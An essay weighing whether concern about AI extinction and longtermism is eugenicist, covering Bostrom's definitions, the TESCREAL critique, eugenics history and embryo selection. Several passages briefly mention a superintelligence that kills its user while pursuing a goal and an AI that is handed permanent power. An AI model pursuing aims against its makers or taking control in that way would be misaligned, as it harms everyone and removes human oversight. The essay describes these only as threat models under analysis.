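# Is concern about AI extinction eugenicist? The charge against longtermism and the question of dehumanisation

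## Existential risk, longtermism and the charges against them

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of permanently and drastically destroying humanity's future potential. People who study such risks usually rank advanced artificial intelligence (AI) among the most serious, and many of them hold longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. Since 2021 the philosopher Émile P. Torres, later joined by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, has attacked longtermism. Both argue that it descends from eugenics, the project of improving the hereditary qualities of a population, and that it treats poor and disadvantaged people as expendable for the sake of a vast future. Defenders answer that the critics overstate the connection to eugenics, that giving every life equal weight is the opposite of dehumanising anyone, and that people can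 fear an AI that could kill everyone without being longtermists.

### What counts as an existential risk

The term "existential risk" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose paper *Existential Risks* (2002) sorted dangers by how many people they reach and whether those people can recover. A stolen car is personal and endurable. Genocide is local and terminal, since it annihilates a people, while the thinning of the ozone layer is global but endurable. Existential risks are both global and terminal, meaning that a bad outcome "would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom's examples include nuclear war, engineered viruses and a badly programmed superintelligence. In the last case, someone gives the machine a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing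 the person who asked.

Bostrom classed a conventional world war, or a Nazi-style Reich that lasted ten years, as "endurable" for humanity, because humanity could eventually recover. He added that such events would be extremely horrible and that "endurable" does not mean acceptable. But he also wrote that, for humankind as a whole, even the worst catastrophes of the past were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". Torres later used "mere ripples" in the title of a short book against longtermism.

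Eleven years later, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) reworded the second half of the definition to cover the permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential for *desirable* future development. Besides going extinct, humanity could lose that potential by stagnating permanently, by reaching advanced technology in an irreparably flawed form, or by reaching it without such flaws and later ruining its prospects.

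Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life, not the species *Homo sapiens*. He argued that if our descendants changed themselves so much that they no longer belonged to our species, this need not be a catastrophe and might be very desirable. Permanently preventing any such change, he argued, might itself be an existential catastrophe. This is transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to go beyond present human capacities. Someone who fears that an AI will kill everyone can reject all of these views. But they appear in one of the field's founding papers, so critics have a textual reason to suspect that "humanity's potential" means a better kind of human.

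Many writers use the term only for extinction. *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* pointed out that this use doesn't match Bostrom's "terminal" outcomes, which include some that people survive with a lasting loss in quality of life. Torres wrote the article in 2015 for IEET, a think tank sympathetic to transhumanism.

Bostrom's reason for setting extinction apart from other catastrophes comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In 1984 Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills all of them. Most people think the bigger difference is between peace and the first war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater, because the second would also prevent all future generations from existing.

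### Longtermism, weak and strong

Longtermism turns Parfit's thought into a claim about priorities. The Conversation's review of *What We Owe the Future*, by the philosopher William MacAskill, quotes his definition: "positively influencing the longterm future is a key moral priority of our time". Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025) still use nearly the same words in *Essays on Longtermism*, a collection by supporters and critics.

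MacAskill rests longtermism on three premises: people not yet born matter morally, their number may be enormous, and what we do now can improve their lives. To support the first, he imagines a hiker who drops a glass bottle on a trail. If a child will cut herself on the shards, the hiker has the same reason to clear them up whether she comes next week or in a hundred years. MacAskill needs to claim only that future people matter significantly, and he does not say that they must always get the same weight as present people. He allows that people may favour their families and fellow citizens, and may owe something extra to contemporaries who have benefited them. For the second premise, he calculates that if humanity lasts as long as a typical mammal species, at its present numbers, future people will outnumber the living by about ten thousand to one.

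The third premise is the hardest to defend, since the effects of most actions fade or become unpredictable long before a thousand years pass. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) accept that this is true of many decisions, but they look for exceptions in what they call persistent states, which the world tends to stay in once it enters them. Extinction is the clearest example, because humanity would almost certainly not evolve a second time. Another is a dictatorship that uses superintelligent AI to police its subjects and then hands power to the AI, which does not age or die. Anything that changes the probability of ending up in a good persistent state rather than a bad one therefore has effects that do not fade.

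The same paper defends strong longtermism, the view that effects on the far future are the most important feature of our most important choices today. The "far future" means everything after a surprisingly long time from now, say a hundred years. These choices are how a society or a person spends money that could go to any cause, and which career a person chooses. Stated precisely, the thesis about value is that, in these choices, every option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good in the far future than in the near future.

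The second part rests on a short calculation. Suppose that the most good any option can do in the near future is 1 unit, and that some option does 10 units of good in the far future without doing net harm in the near future. The best option overall must then be worth at least 10. Any option worth nine-tenths of the best is worth at least 9, and at most 1 of those 9 units can come from the near future, so at least 8 come from the far future. The logic is hard to fault, and the dispute is over whether the ratio is anything like ten to one. Greaves and MacAskill use malaria bed nets, which save a life for about $4,000, as their yardstick for the near future. They say that the benefits available in the far future are many times larger, without calling this one small.

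In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, MacAskill said he felt very confident in the weak form of longtermism. He called the claim that the long-term future is the *most* important thing much more controversial, and he was less happy to defend it in public. An objection can therefore refute strong longtermism without refuting the weak form.

Greaves and MacAskill present their central case in terms of expected value, which is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, summed over all outcomes. Suppose a rescue team can either save 10 people for certain or try a route with a 1 in 100 chance of saving 2,000 people and otherwise save nobody. The expected number saved on the risky route is 0.01 × 2,000 + 0.99 × 0 = 20. A team that maximises expected value should take the risky route, although it will almost certainly save no one.

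If extinction would mean losing the entire future, then even a tiny reduction in its probability has the same expected value as saving a great many lives. Much of the worry that longtermism treats people as expendable starts from this reasoning. Greaves and MacAskill themselves regard their argument's reliance on tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs as one of the most likely reasons for it to fail. Bostrom proposed that altruists maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, but he called this at best a rule of thumb, since there are other moral ends.

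### The three communities

Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good with given resources. It did not initially focus on the far future. In 2009 MacAskill co-founded an organisation that has raised hundreds of millions of dollars to fund bed nets, deworming medicine and other things, and he writes that the idea of helping unknown future people did not move him at first.

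AI safety researchers study misalignment (AI systems that pursue aims their makers did not intend), misuse, and loss of human control over highly capable systems. AI ethics researchers study harms that AI systems cause, such as discrimination, surveillance and exploitation. The AI safety community has drawn heavily on effective altruists for people and money, and many in AI ethics distrust that connection. These ties do not determine what any one person believes, since a safety researcher may have no interest in effective altruism, and many effective altruists still give to malaria charities.

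### How the charge arose

For about the first ten years of their career, Torres considered themselves a transhumanist, a longtermist and an effective altruist. They wrote two books on existential threats, in 2016 and 2017, and for some months held a visiting post at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

Their break became widely visible in 2021. That July, after the short book, Torres published the essay *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* in Current Affairs. It begins with a remark by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a donor to existential-risk research, that climate change would not be an existential risk without a runaway scenario. Torres saw in the remark a doctrine that the suffering of millions hardly matters so long as humanity survives to fulfil its potential.

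The essay quotes Bostrom's warning against frittering altruism away on "feel-good projects of suboptimal efficacy", and a passage in which the philosopher Nick Beckstead ranks saving a life in a rich country above saving one in a poor country, other things being equal. Torres concluded that longtermism has "all the ingredients necessary for a genocidal catastrophe", and raised the suggestion that it supports white supremacy. The main complaints are sacrifice and neglect, and eugenics became central to the case later.

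In October 2021 Torres published a longer attack, *Against longtermism*, in the magazine Aeon. Writing as "a former longtermist", Torres called the view "quite possibly the most dangerous secular belief system in the world today". Effective altruists replied on their own forum. Haydn Belfield, in *Response to Phil Torres’ ‘The Case Against Longtermism’*, addressed Torres's earlier short book. He granted that many of its criticisms of Bostrom are right, but argued that they don't apply to newer statements of the view by MacAskill, Greaves and the philosopher Toby Ord. A sharper reply, *response to recent criticisms of longtermism*, dealt mainly with the Aeon essay and accused Torres of misdescribing longtermism and ignoring how much longtermists differ.

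Gebru was a leading AI ethics researcher. She co-led Google's AI ethics team until the end of 2020 and founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) a year later. In 2022 she began to criticise effective altruism publicly, objecting to how its money and fears influenced AI research.

She and Torres then joined forces. Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, the transcript of an event with both of them, records that they coined the acronym TESCREAL while Torres was curating a series for the site on eugenics in the twenty-first century. The letters stand for seven outlooks:

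- transhumanism;
- extropianism, an early and optimistic branch of transhumanism;
- singularitarianism, the expectation that machine intelligence will soon transform the world;
- cosmism, which looks to the spread of intelligence through space;
- rationalism, here an online community devoted to better reasoning;
- effective altruism;
- longtermism.

In its notice for the event, Truthdig called the bundle's vision of the future "neo-eugenic". On its *TESCREAL* page, DAIR dates the word to 2023 and credits it to Gebru and Torres's joint paper, although the journal *First Monday* published that paper only in April 2024. According to DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru and Torres argue in the paper that the moral framework behind much of the drive to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people in every area) is rooted in eugenics.

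That thesis is about the people who build such systems at least as much as those who fear them. Torres sees little difference between the two groups, and has called the conflict between effective altruists and accelerationists, who want faster AI development, a "family dispute". Others doubt that the seven outlooks belong together. In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, Brennan questions whether the label is informative and objects that Torres writes as if anyone who holds one of the beliefs holds them all.

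### Five claims in one charge

"Longtermism is eugenicist" can mean at least five different claims, and each could be true while the other four are false. Critics and defenders often fail to address each other's arguments because they have different claims in mind.

The ancestry claim is the historical claim that the ideas descend from eugenics. Relevant evidence includes letters, citations, memberships and funding, as well as signs that the ideas have other sources. For example, Bostrom's 2002 paper treats the first atomic test as the first man-made existential risk, and his 2013 paper uses Parfit's example of nuclear war. But descent alone would not show that a present-day doctrine is eugenicist, just as the eugenic interests of early statisticians do not make calculating a correlation eugenicist.

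To test the content claim, that longtermism itself is eugenicist, we have to compare what longtermists assert with a definition of eugenics. None of MacAskill's three premises mentions heredity, so a critic who makes this claim has to find support elsewhere, such as in Bostrom's hopes for posthuman descendants, and then show that longtermists are committed to those further ideas, not just associated with them.

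The attitudes claim is that adherents hold discriminatory views. Essays, emails and recorded remarks can show whether the person who made them holds such views, but not whether a movement of thousands does. For that, one would want surveys, or at least evidence of how other members reacted when the remarks came out.

According to the implication claim, longtermism licenses sacrificing disadvantaged people. The test is whether that conclusion follows from longtermism's premises, including any premise that limits what people may do for a good result. Longtermists' personal character doesn't settle this, because a theory has the same implications whether the people who hold it are kind or bigoted. Greaves and MacAskill consider whether their argument would justify atrocities such as the guillotine of the French Revolution and deny that it would, so the dispute is over whether they can justify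 that denial.

The effect claim is that concern for the far future draws attention and money away from disadvantaged people now. The relevant evidence is budgets, grant records, research output, press coverage and how legislators spend their time. In 2021, Greaves and MacAskill put the yearly spending of the one major foundation then focused on AI risk at under $30 million, but that figure is long out of date. Even a current total would not show diversion, because money given to AI safety leaves the poor worse off only if it would otherwise have gone to them. That would be true of a donor who stopped funding bed nets to fund AI research, but not of one who would otherwise have spent the money on themselves.

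## What makes a view eugenicist

Whether longtermism is eugenicist in content depends on what "eugenicist" means, and the parties to the dispute use the word differently. Some reserve it for programmes like the forced sterilisations of the twentieth century, while others apply it to every couple that has a prenatal test.

### From Galton to the sterilisation laws

The British scientist Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" in 1883. He called eugenics "the science of improving stock" and wanted it to give "the more suitable races or strains of blood a better chance of prevailing" over less suitable ones (quoted in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science). By 1904 he was describing it more mildly, as a science of "all influences that improve the inborn qualities of a race" (quoted in Hektoen International, 2019). Both times he defined eugenics in terms of groups and did not mention force.

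"Positive" eugenics encourages some births and "negative" eugenics prevents others. According to the encyclopedia Eugenics Archives, Caleb Saleeby, a British follower of Galton, explained that positive eugenics would encourage "the parenthood of the worthy" and negative eugenics would discourage that of "the unworthy". His list of the unworthy included deaf people and the "feeble-minded". In the United States, positive eugenics took the form of "Fitter Family" contests, where families competed for prizes at county fairs much as livestock did, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eugenics* (2014).

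Negative eugenics did far more damage than positive eugenics. Indiana passed the first effective American sterilisation law in 1907, and the Supreme Court upheld Virginia's in *Buck v. Bell* (1927). By the mid-1930s more than 30 states had adopted such laws. About 70 per cent of the traits named in American and Canadian sterilisation laws concerned cognitive ability or mental health, and "feeble-mindedness" was the most frequent. From the 1920s officials used IQ tests supplied by psychologists to identify children as candidates for sterilisation.

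The genetics behind the sterilisation laws was mostly guesswork. A recessive condition appears only in people who inherit two copies of a gene, so sterilising everyone who has the condition still leaves the gene in healthy carriers. Lawmakers assumed that the traits they disliked were dominant, meaning that one copy is enough to cause them. Of the main traits in the laws, only Huntington's disease is dominant, and it appears only in a 1942 amendment in Alberta. California, which had the highest rate of forced sterilisation, often sterilised prisoners, patients in mental institutions and women whom officials considered bad mothers. Some states did not officially stop until the late 1970s.

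Germany went furthest. Under a 1933 law, it sterilised about 400,000 people with disabilities before the war began, then began killing disabled people in a programme that introduced the gas chambers.

### Four candidate marks

The sterilisation laws had four features that might make a view eugenicist: they aimed to improve heredity, served a goal for the population rather than the patient, ranked people by worth, and used coercion.

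A programme can be eugenic without being coercive. Families chose to enter the contests at county fairs, and women chose to use the Repository for Germinal Choice, a sperm bank set up in 1978 to collect sperm from Nobel laureates and others deemed geniuses. Both are standard examples of positive eugenics. Some early eugenicists also rejected any role for the state in deciding who had children. Coercion does make a eugenic programme much worse, and most people now see it as the worst part of this history.

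The ranking mark needs care because ranking traits differs from ranking people. Nearly everyone would prefer that a child not have Tay-Sachs disease, which causes great suffering and usually an early death. That preference implies nothing about the worth of a child who has it. Saleeby, by contrast, applied the word "unworthy" to people. Much of the argument about modern genetics is over whether prospective parents can rank traits without ranking the people who have them.

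### The dispute over liberal eugenics

The philosopher Nicholas Agar defended what he called liberal eugenics, in which parents rather than the state decide whether to select or alter their children's genes. He contrasted it with programmes that served the state, imposed one idea of a good human being and relied on science he called "hopelessly wrong". Parents would have wide freedom, but they could choose only traits that help a child whatever kind of life the child leads. For example, they could choose hearing but could not engineer deafness. Agar would also forbid lightening a child's skin to protect the child from racism, because the practice would reinforce the racism.

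Critics reply that these limits again let the state decide what sorts of children people may have, which liberal eugenics was meant to avoid. Without the limits, though, parents choosing freely in a prejudiced society may together produce something like the results of the old eugenics. Agar thinks a liberal state can set such limits just as it sets others, but he has to say which social goods justify them, and his critics doubt that he has.

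Julian Savulescu argued that parents have a duty to select, not just permission to. His principle of procreative beneficence (2001) holds that parents who can choose among possible children should choose the one whose life can be expected to go best. They do not owe this to any particular child. If a couple implants one embryo instead of another, the child who is born could not have existed under the other choice, and the child who might have been born never exists to be wronged. Savulescu therefore treats the duty as an impersonal one to make the world better. He considers it a moral duty rather than a legal one, so the state may try to persuade parents to comply, as it does with smokers, but should not force them. He accepts that the duty holds even where the resulting choices increase social injustice.

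The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that if a couple's own embryos are likely to have worse lives than someone else's, the duty to have the best child seems to require them to use a donated embryo. Savulescu can answer that other moral reasons, including the couple's freedom, may outweigh the duty. But this answer does not refute Sparrow's larger point in *A not so new eugenics* that, for someone who judges acts by their consequences, the argument for enhancement "follows straightforwardly", because such a person can easily compare worlds with different people and different amounts of happiness.

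Longtermists make comparisons of that kind too, and Sparrow's point gives critics a better argument than guilt by association. But it doesn't establish that concern about extinction is eugenicist, because someone can prefer a future with people in it to an empty one without having any view about which people would be better.

### How wide is the word?

In 2018 Jonathan Anomaly published "Defending eugenics". Activists called for his dismissal, and the philosopher Robert A. Wilson wrote a hostile reply. In *Can ‘eugenics’ be defended?*, Veit, Anomaly and colleagues (2021), including Agar and Peter Singer, argued that critics were using the word "eugenics" as a substitute for an argument. They adopted a definition under which eugenics covers decisions meant to improve "the genetic heritage of a child, a community, or humanity in general".

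The definition is very wide, since a single child is enough to meet it. Veit and colleagues themselves concluded that everyone who considers prenatal testing justifiable is a eugenicist. They pointed out that most pregnant women in the West test for conditions such as Down syndrome, and that genetic counsellors help at-risk ethnic groups avoid having children with Tay-Sachs or sickle cell disease. They also compared selecting embryos with avoiding mercury or heavy drinking in pregnancy, arguing that all of these aim to prevent a disability and differ only in whether its source is genetic or environmental. In their view, eugenics, unlike slavery, includes both good and bad practices, so calling a practice eugenic does not establish whether it is wrong.

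Wilson (2021), in *Eugenics offended*, called the conclusion about prenatal testing "simply false". A woman may want a test for her own health or to plan for her family, and someone choosing a sperm donor may want to preserve a stigmatised trait. Wilson defined eugenics as ideas, practices, policies and laws that aim to improve humans across generations by changing the balance of desirable and undesirable traits in a population. He argued that eugenics is broader than genetic enhancement, since eugenicists have used immigration controls, bans on interracial marriage and the removal of children from their parents.

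Wilson's argument about testing is the stronger one. A couple who end a pregnancy after a diagnosis are usually thinking about their own child and family, and calling them eugenicist for that decision alone removes most of the word's meaning. But his own definition is looser than it looks. He wrote that heritable traits have "typically" been a focus, and in a footnote he left open whether persuading people to become vegetarian in order to improve humankind would count as eugenics. If it did, much public education would also count.

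Some critics do not want a narrower definition of "eugenic". Biopolitical Philosophy's *Bioethics has Always Been Eugenic* (2021) took the paper by Veit and colleagues as confirmation that the "transhumanist/eugenic 'fringe'" of bioethics is really its core. The post and the paper it attacks agree that much of bioethics is eugenic, but disagree about whether calling it that is a criticism.

### The disability-rights objection

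Disability theorists object to screening out embryos or fetuses with a disability, whether or not the practice is called eugenicist. They argue that it sends a message to people who live with that disability, which Susan Wendell put as "We do not want any more like you". Philosophers call this the expressivist argument, and many who make it defend a woman's legal right to abortion. Adrienne Asch distinguished a woman who does not want any child from one who is eager for a child but rejects this particular fetus because of a test result, and so judges everything the child might have been by a single trait.

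Savulescu, Jonathan Glover and others reply that one can value a person while regarding the person's disability as bad. People do this constantly outside genetics. *Can ‘eugenics’ be defended?* has a co-author with type 1 diabetes. The paper acknowledges that a world with no new diabetics would deprive him of fellowship and weaken the incentive to find treatments, but he still sees value in preventing the disease.

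The reply shows that screening does not logically imply contempt. It works less well for people who regard a disability as central to who they are, as many Deaf people do, since they can't easily feel valued when told "we value you but not your deafness". It also doesn't answer the complaint that parents often decide out of ignorance and prejudice. Studies suggest that 80 to 90 per cent of parents end the pregnancy after a diagnosis of certain disorders. Chris Kaposy, who is pro-choice, argues that misinformation about life with Down syndrome drives many of these decisions. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that researchers have not adequately explored the empirical question of whether the practice itself makes people think worse of disabled people.

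### Choosing embryos by predicted intelligence

Selecting embryos for intelligence directly connects this debate with existential-risk research. Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, analysed how feasible the practice was, how soon it might arrive and how it could affect society. Carl Shulman co-wrote the paper while he was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, according to MIRI's *New Paper* (2013).

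The method relies on polygenic scores. Researchers collect DNA and a measurement of some trait, such as an intelligence test result, from a very large number of people. They then estimate how strongly each of many common genetic variants is associated with a higher or lower result. Each variant has a tiny effect. A polygenic score adds up the variants a person carries, weighted by those estimates. In IVF, a laboratory can take a few cells from each embryo, read the DNA and compute the score, and the parents can then have the embryo with the highest score implanted.

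The expected gain depends on how widely the predicted values vary among one couple's embryos. Shulman and Bostrom assumed a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points, according to *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post that reports their table. The best of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and 1.54 × 7.5 gives the 11.5 points they projected for choosing one embryo out of ten. The gain grows much more slowly than the number of embryos. On the same assumption, choosing the better of two would give about 4 points and the best of a hundred about 19.

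The weak point is the standard deviation of 7.5 points. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 in the whole population, and the genetic variance among siblings is half that among unrelated people. If a score predicts a share *s* of the variance in the population, its predictions for a couple's embryos have a standard deviation of 15 × √(*s*/2). This equals 7.5 only if *s* is one half, and no existing score predicts close to that share.

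Later estimates are lower because they replace that half with a smaller share. Gwern, in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, used data from 2016 and 2017 suggesting that common variants explain at least a third of the variance, and calculated an upper bound of 9 points for the best of ten embryos. The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* used a large sibling study that put the share at 14 per cent, which gives about 6 points even with the best score that could be built from such data. The score available in 2022 explained 4.9 per cent, which gives less than 4 points by the same formula.

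For comparison, a person's score changes by about 8 points on average when they retake the test after a month. The Infinitesimal also warns that ten healthy embryos is an optimistic number, and that family studies have found as yet unexplained relationships between parents' and children's genes.

Shulman and Bostrom expected "significant (but likely not drastic)" effects over fifty years. They thought a further technique, iterated embryo selection, could bring much larger changes. Scientists would select embryos, turn their stem cells into sperm and eggs, cross these to make new embryos and repeat the cycle, fitting several generations into a few years. Children born this way would be less closely related to the parents who raised them.

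Companies that screen embryos mostly sell predictions of disease. Orchid offers scores for schizophrenia, bipolar disorder, Alzheimer's disease, cancer and other conditions, and *Screening embryos for polygenic disease risk* notes that this screening is already available to IVF patients in some countries. The advertised benefits can be misleading. By The Infinitesimal's figures, choosing among ten embryos could cut the risk of severe obesity by nearly 45 per cent but would lower the average child's body mass index by only about one point. Many children would fall just below the threshold for severe obesity and still have almost the same health problems.

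Selecting embryos for intelligence is also possible commercially, or nearly so. A reader's comment at the online magazine Aporia reports that a calculator on the company Herasight's website shows a gain of about 7 IQ points from choosing the best of ten embryos. This figure is second-hand and comes from a seller, so it deserves little weight, though it is close to the independent estimate of 6. In the interview *How Much Can Embryo Selection Increase IQ?*, Anomaly discusses why most parents don't just choose the embryo with the highest predicted IQ, and the trade-offs between intelligence and health.

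Clinical researchers remain unconvinced that polygenic embryo screening is useful, even for disease. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening in best-prognosis preimplantation genetic testing* examined scores for breast cancer risk and found that differences between a couple's embryos were usually modest. It did not support using the scores on their own in routine care.

### The marks applied to five cases

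| Case | Aims to improve heredity | Goal for a population | Ranks people by worth | Coercion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced sterilisation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Prenatal screening | Sometimes | Rarely for parents; possibly for a public programme | Disputed | No |
| Iodised salt | No | Yes | No | Slight, where the law requires it |
| Choosing embryos by predicted intelligence | Yes | Rarely for parents; yes if the aim is national or scientific progress | Disputed | No |
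| Preventing human extinction | No | Yes | No | Not in itself |

A lack of iodine during pregnancy harms a child's brain. Adding iodine to salt therefore raises the intelligence of whole populations, which is what some eugenicists said they wanted, yet hardly anyone objects to it. By Veit and colleagues' reasoning about mercury and alcohol, selecting embryos for intelligence should be equally innocent. But their analogy leaves out that iodine helps a child who will exist anyway, while selection brings one possible child into existence in place of another. This difference doesn't necessarily make selection wrong, but it explains why disabled people can feel that selection, unlike a public health measure, is aimed at people like them.

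The case also shows that a goal for the population is not enough to make a policy eugenic. If the definition did not also require a concern with heredity, it would include vaccination and schooling as well as the salt policy.

Preventing extinction is a population-level goal because it aims to protect everyone. It does not require improving the gene pool or deciding who should have children. A successful asteroid defence, for example, saves disabled and non-disabled people alike and leaves the mix of inherited traits unchanged.

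### A narrow and a broad definition

On a narrow definition, eugenics is the project of improving a population's hereditary qualities, guided by a ranking of some people as fitter than others to have descendants. Galton's 1883 wording and the sterilisation laws fit this definition, but preventing extinction and MacAskill's three premises for longtermism do not. Even on this definition, some work by existential-risk thinkers is still open to the charge. Bostrom's 2002 paper lists "dysgenic" pressures among the possible threats to humanity, which makes a population's heredity a concern. Shulman and Bostrom's abstract opens with the importance of human capital for economies and scientific progress, so they too were considering more than the welfare of one couple's child. Their paper is more an analysis than a proposal, and whether it ranks people or only traits can be disputed, as it can for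 embryo selection in general.

On a broad definition, eugenics is any attempt to give future people better inherited traits, whoever makes the choice. This covers liberal eugenics, the genetic side of transhumanism, and at least part of Bostrom's hope for descendants who have changed themselves beyond our species. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science applies a still looser standard when it says that effective altruism and transhumanism "coalesce with eugenic thinking" in aiming at human improvement and looking to new technologies for it. That may be fair to transhumanists, but it poorly describes effective altruists who buy bed nets to prevent malaria.

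Critics can reasonably use the broad definition and call a good deal of longtermist writing eugenic. But that definition also covers a couple that tests for Tay-Sachs, so critics need a further argument, about ranking, coercion or the effect on disabled people, to show that the writing is objectionable. Most readers who see longtermism described as eugenicist will think of the sterilisation laws, and showing that a view meets the broad definition is not enough to justify that comparison. Even on the broad definition, trying to stop an AI from killing everyone is not eugenic, unless the reason for saving humanity is that better kinds of people will replace the present ones.

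## The argument from intellectual ancestry

Gebru and Torres argue that eugenics lies behind the drive to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), and they base this argument more on history than on a definition. Their paper appeared in 2024 in *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power*, a special issue of First Monday.

Some critics go further than Gebru and Torres, who claim eugenic roots only for the moral framework behind "much of" the goal of building AGI. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023), which maps the quarrel between AI ethics and AI alignment researchers, reports a claim that all concerns about alignment are fundamentally rooted in eugenics.

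### How the argument runs

According to Anuja Jaiswal's summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute (2025), Gebru and Torres draw on the writings of leading figures in the movement, journalists' investigations of its projects and finances, and histories of eugenics and transhumanism.

Gebru and Torres divide eugenics into two waves. The first began with Galton and declined in the 1970s. It worked by influencing who had children, so any improvement would have taken generations. The second began in the 1990s, when genetic engineering and other biotechnology made it seem possible to improve people within one generation. Second-wave eugenicists leave the choice to individuals, much as Agar's liberal eugenics does, and say they have nothing to do with the old prejudices. Gebru and Torres doubt this, and call the seven TESCREAL outlooks the prime example of the second wave.

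They argue that the seven have four things in common:

- common roots in transhumanism, and many of the same members;
- a belief that AGI will bring either paradise or apocalypse;
- the discriminatory attitudes of first-wave eugenics, along with its preoccupation with IQ;
- great influence, thanks to billionaires who have put tens of billions of dollars into the bundle.

Set out in steps, the argument is:

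1. Transhumanism descends from first-wave eugenics.
2. The other six outlooks grew out of transhumanism or are closely tied to it.
3. These outlooks drive the race to build AGI.
4. The discriminatory attitudes of the eugenicists came down with the ideas and are still widespread.
5. So the framework behind AGI is still eugenicist.

Gebru and Torres's argument depends on the history still affecting the movement. In their abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reproduces, they say that the same racism, classism, ableism and sexism remain widespread in the movement "as a result" of these roots.

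### From Huxley to the Extropians

The evolutionary biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957. He wrote that the human species could transcend itself "in its entirety, as humanity", and he thought controlling heredity would be part of this, according to Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, a digest of Gebru and Torres's paper. He became president of the British Eugenics Society in 1959.

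Huxley was a committed eugenicist. Weindling (2012), in *Julian Huxley and the Continuity of Eugenics in Twentieth-century Britain*, says he contributed considerably to eugenic thought and examines how far his interwar commitments survived the Second World War. The Los Angeles Review of Books' *Eugenics and the Modern Synthesis, Part II* says he "personifies" the meeting of genetics, eugenics and modern evolutionary theory.

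So Huxley, a committed eugenicist, gave transhumanism its name and one of its first manifestos, but it is harder to show that he influenced its later followers. The first organised group of modern transhumanists was the Extropy Institute, which Max More and Tom Morrow founded in 1988, three decades after Huxley's essay. The Extropians were libertarians who wanted free individuals and free markets to steer the future, while Huxley advocated social planning. A historian would want reading lists, citations or letters as evidence that they got their ideas from him, since two groups can use the same word without one having learned it from the other.

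Transhumanists give a different account of their origins. Bostrom has called transhumanism "an outgrowth of secular humanism and the Enlightenment". But Huxley was also the first president of the British Humanist Association, so both accounts could be true. In a later encyclopedia entry on TESCREAL, Torres names a second root, nineteenth-century Russian Cosmism. Its founder, Nikolai Fedorov, was a devout Orthodox Christian who believed that humanity's common task was to resurrect the dead. Fedorov's faith does not show that the AI laboratories are Orthodox Christian projects, because a movement need not keep the beliefs of its intellectual ancestors.

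Gebru and Torres also point to the Extropians' mailing list, where in 1996 some members ranked races by intelligence and others worried that the press would call the movement "neo-eugenics". The messages are evidence of what those members believed, and they show that others saw the resemblance to eugenics, but they don't show that the ideas came from Huxley.

The first step is partly established. Transhumanism took its name from a eugenicist, Julian Huxley, and the aim of taking charge of human heredity passed from eugenics to transhumanism, by whatever route. That aim makes the genetic side of transhumanism eugenic on the broad definition, and would do so even without Huxley.

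### Are the seven outlooks one movement?

Shared membership is easiest to document for the older outlooks. Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, were both active Extropians in the 1990s, and another Extropian coined "singularitarian" in 1991. Bostrom and David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. Yudkowsky founded the organisation that became MIRI in 2000 and the rationalist website LessWrong in 2009. Between them, Bostrom and Yudkowsky are connected to every outlook in the acronym except cosmism, for which Gebru and Torres rely on the AI researcher Ben Goertzel and his *Cosmist Manifesto* (2010).

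Effective altruism is the hardest of the seven to fit in, because it began with a focus on global poverty. Gleiberman (2023) gives the most ambitious answer in *Effective Altruism*, a working paper from the University of Antwerp. She calls effective altruism a "Trojan horse for transhumanism", a way for its leaders and funders to make transhumanist goals look like the natural next step for foreign aid.

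Her account begins in the late 1990s, when the Extropians' hostility to government embarrassed transhumanists who wanted academics to take them seriously. In 2002 James Hughes, a leading figure in the World Transhumanist Association, advised the movement to reject its "elitist anarcho-capitalist roots" and to support government action to make new technologies safe and share them fairly. Transhumanists then began to present their aims as humanitarian, in two ways.

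Some said their technologies would save lives. The gerontologist Aubrey de Grey argued that ageing kills over 100,000 people a day, so curing it would save more lives than anything else, including feeding the starving. In 2002 Yudkowsky's institute asked donors whether a small gift could do more good anywhere else.

Others stressed danger, and Gleiberman thinks this worked better. Her key text is Bostrom's 2003 paper on "astronomical waste", in which he calculated that settling nearby galaxies one second sooner would add more than 10²⁹ human lives. He concluded that a utilitarian should still put reducing existential risk ahead of speeding up settlement, because a delay loses only a tiny part of the future, while extinction loses all of it. Gleiberman notes that the technologies he thought most dangerous, such as superintelligent AI, were the same ones that transhumanists hoped to build.

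She shows convincingly that the agenda stayed much the same. The Extropians' goals closely resemble the projects that an effective altruist fund backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX wanted to support in 2022. Transhumanists were also asking where a dollar does the most good years before effective altruism had a name.

But a Trojan horse requires an intention to deceive, and the same facts fit a more ordinary explanation. Philosophers who wanted to give efficiently met transhumanists who had an argument about efficient giving, and the argument persuaded many of the philosophers. This explanation fits better with MacAskill's own account, in which the idea of helping future people did not move him at first. It also fits better with effective altruists continuing to pay for bed nets. If poverty relief had been only a disguise, they could have stopped once longtermism had its own funders.

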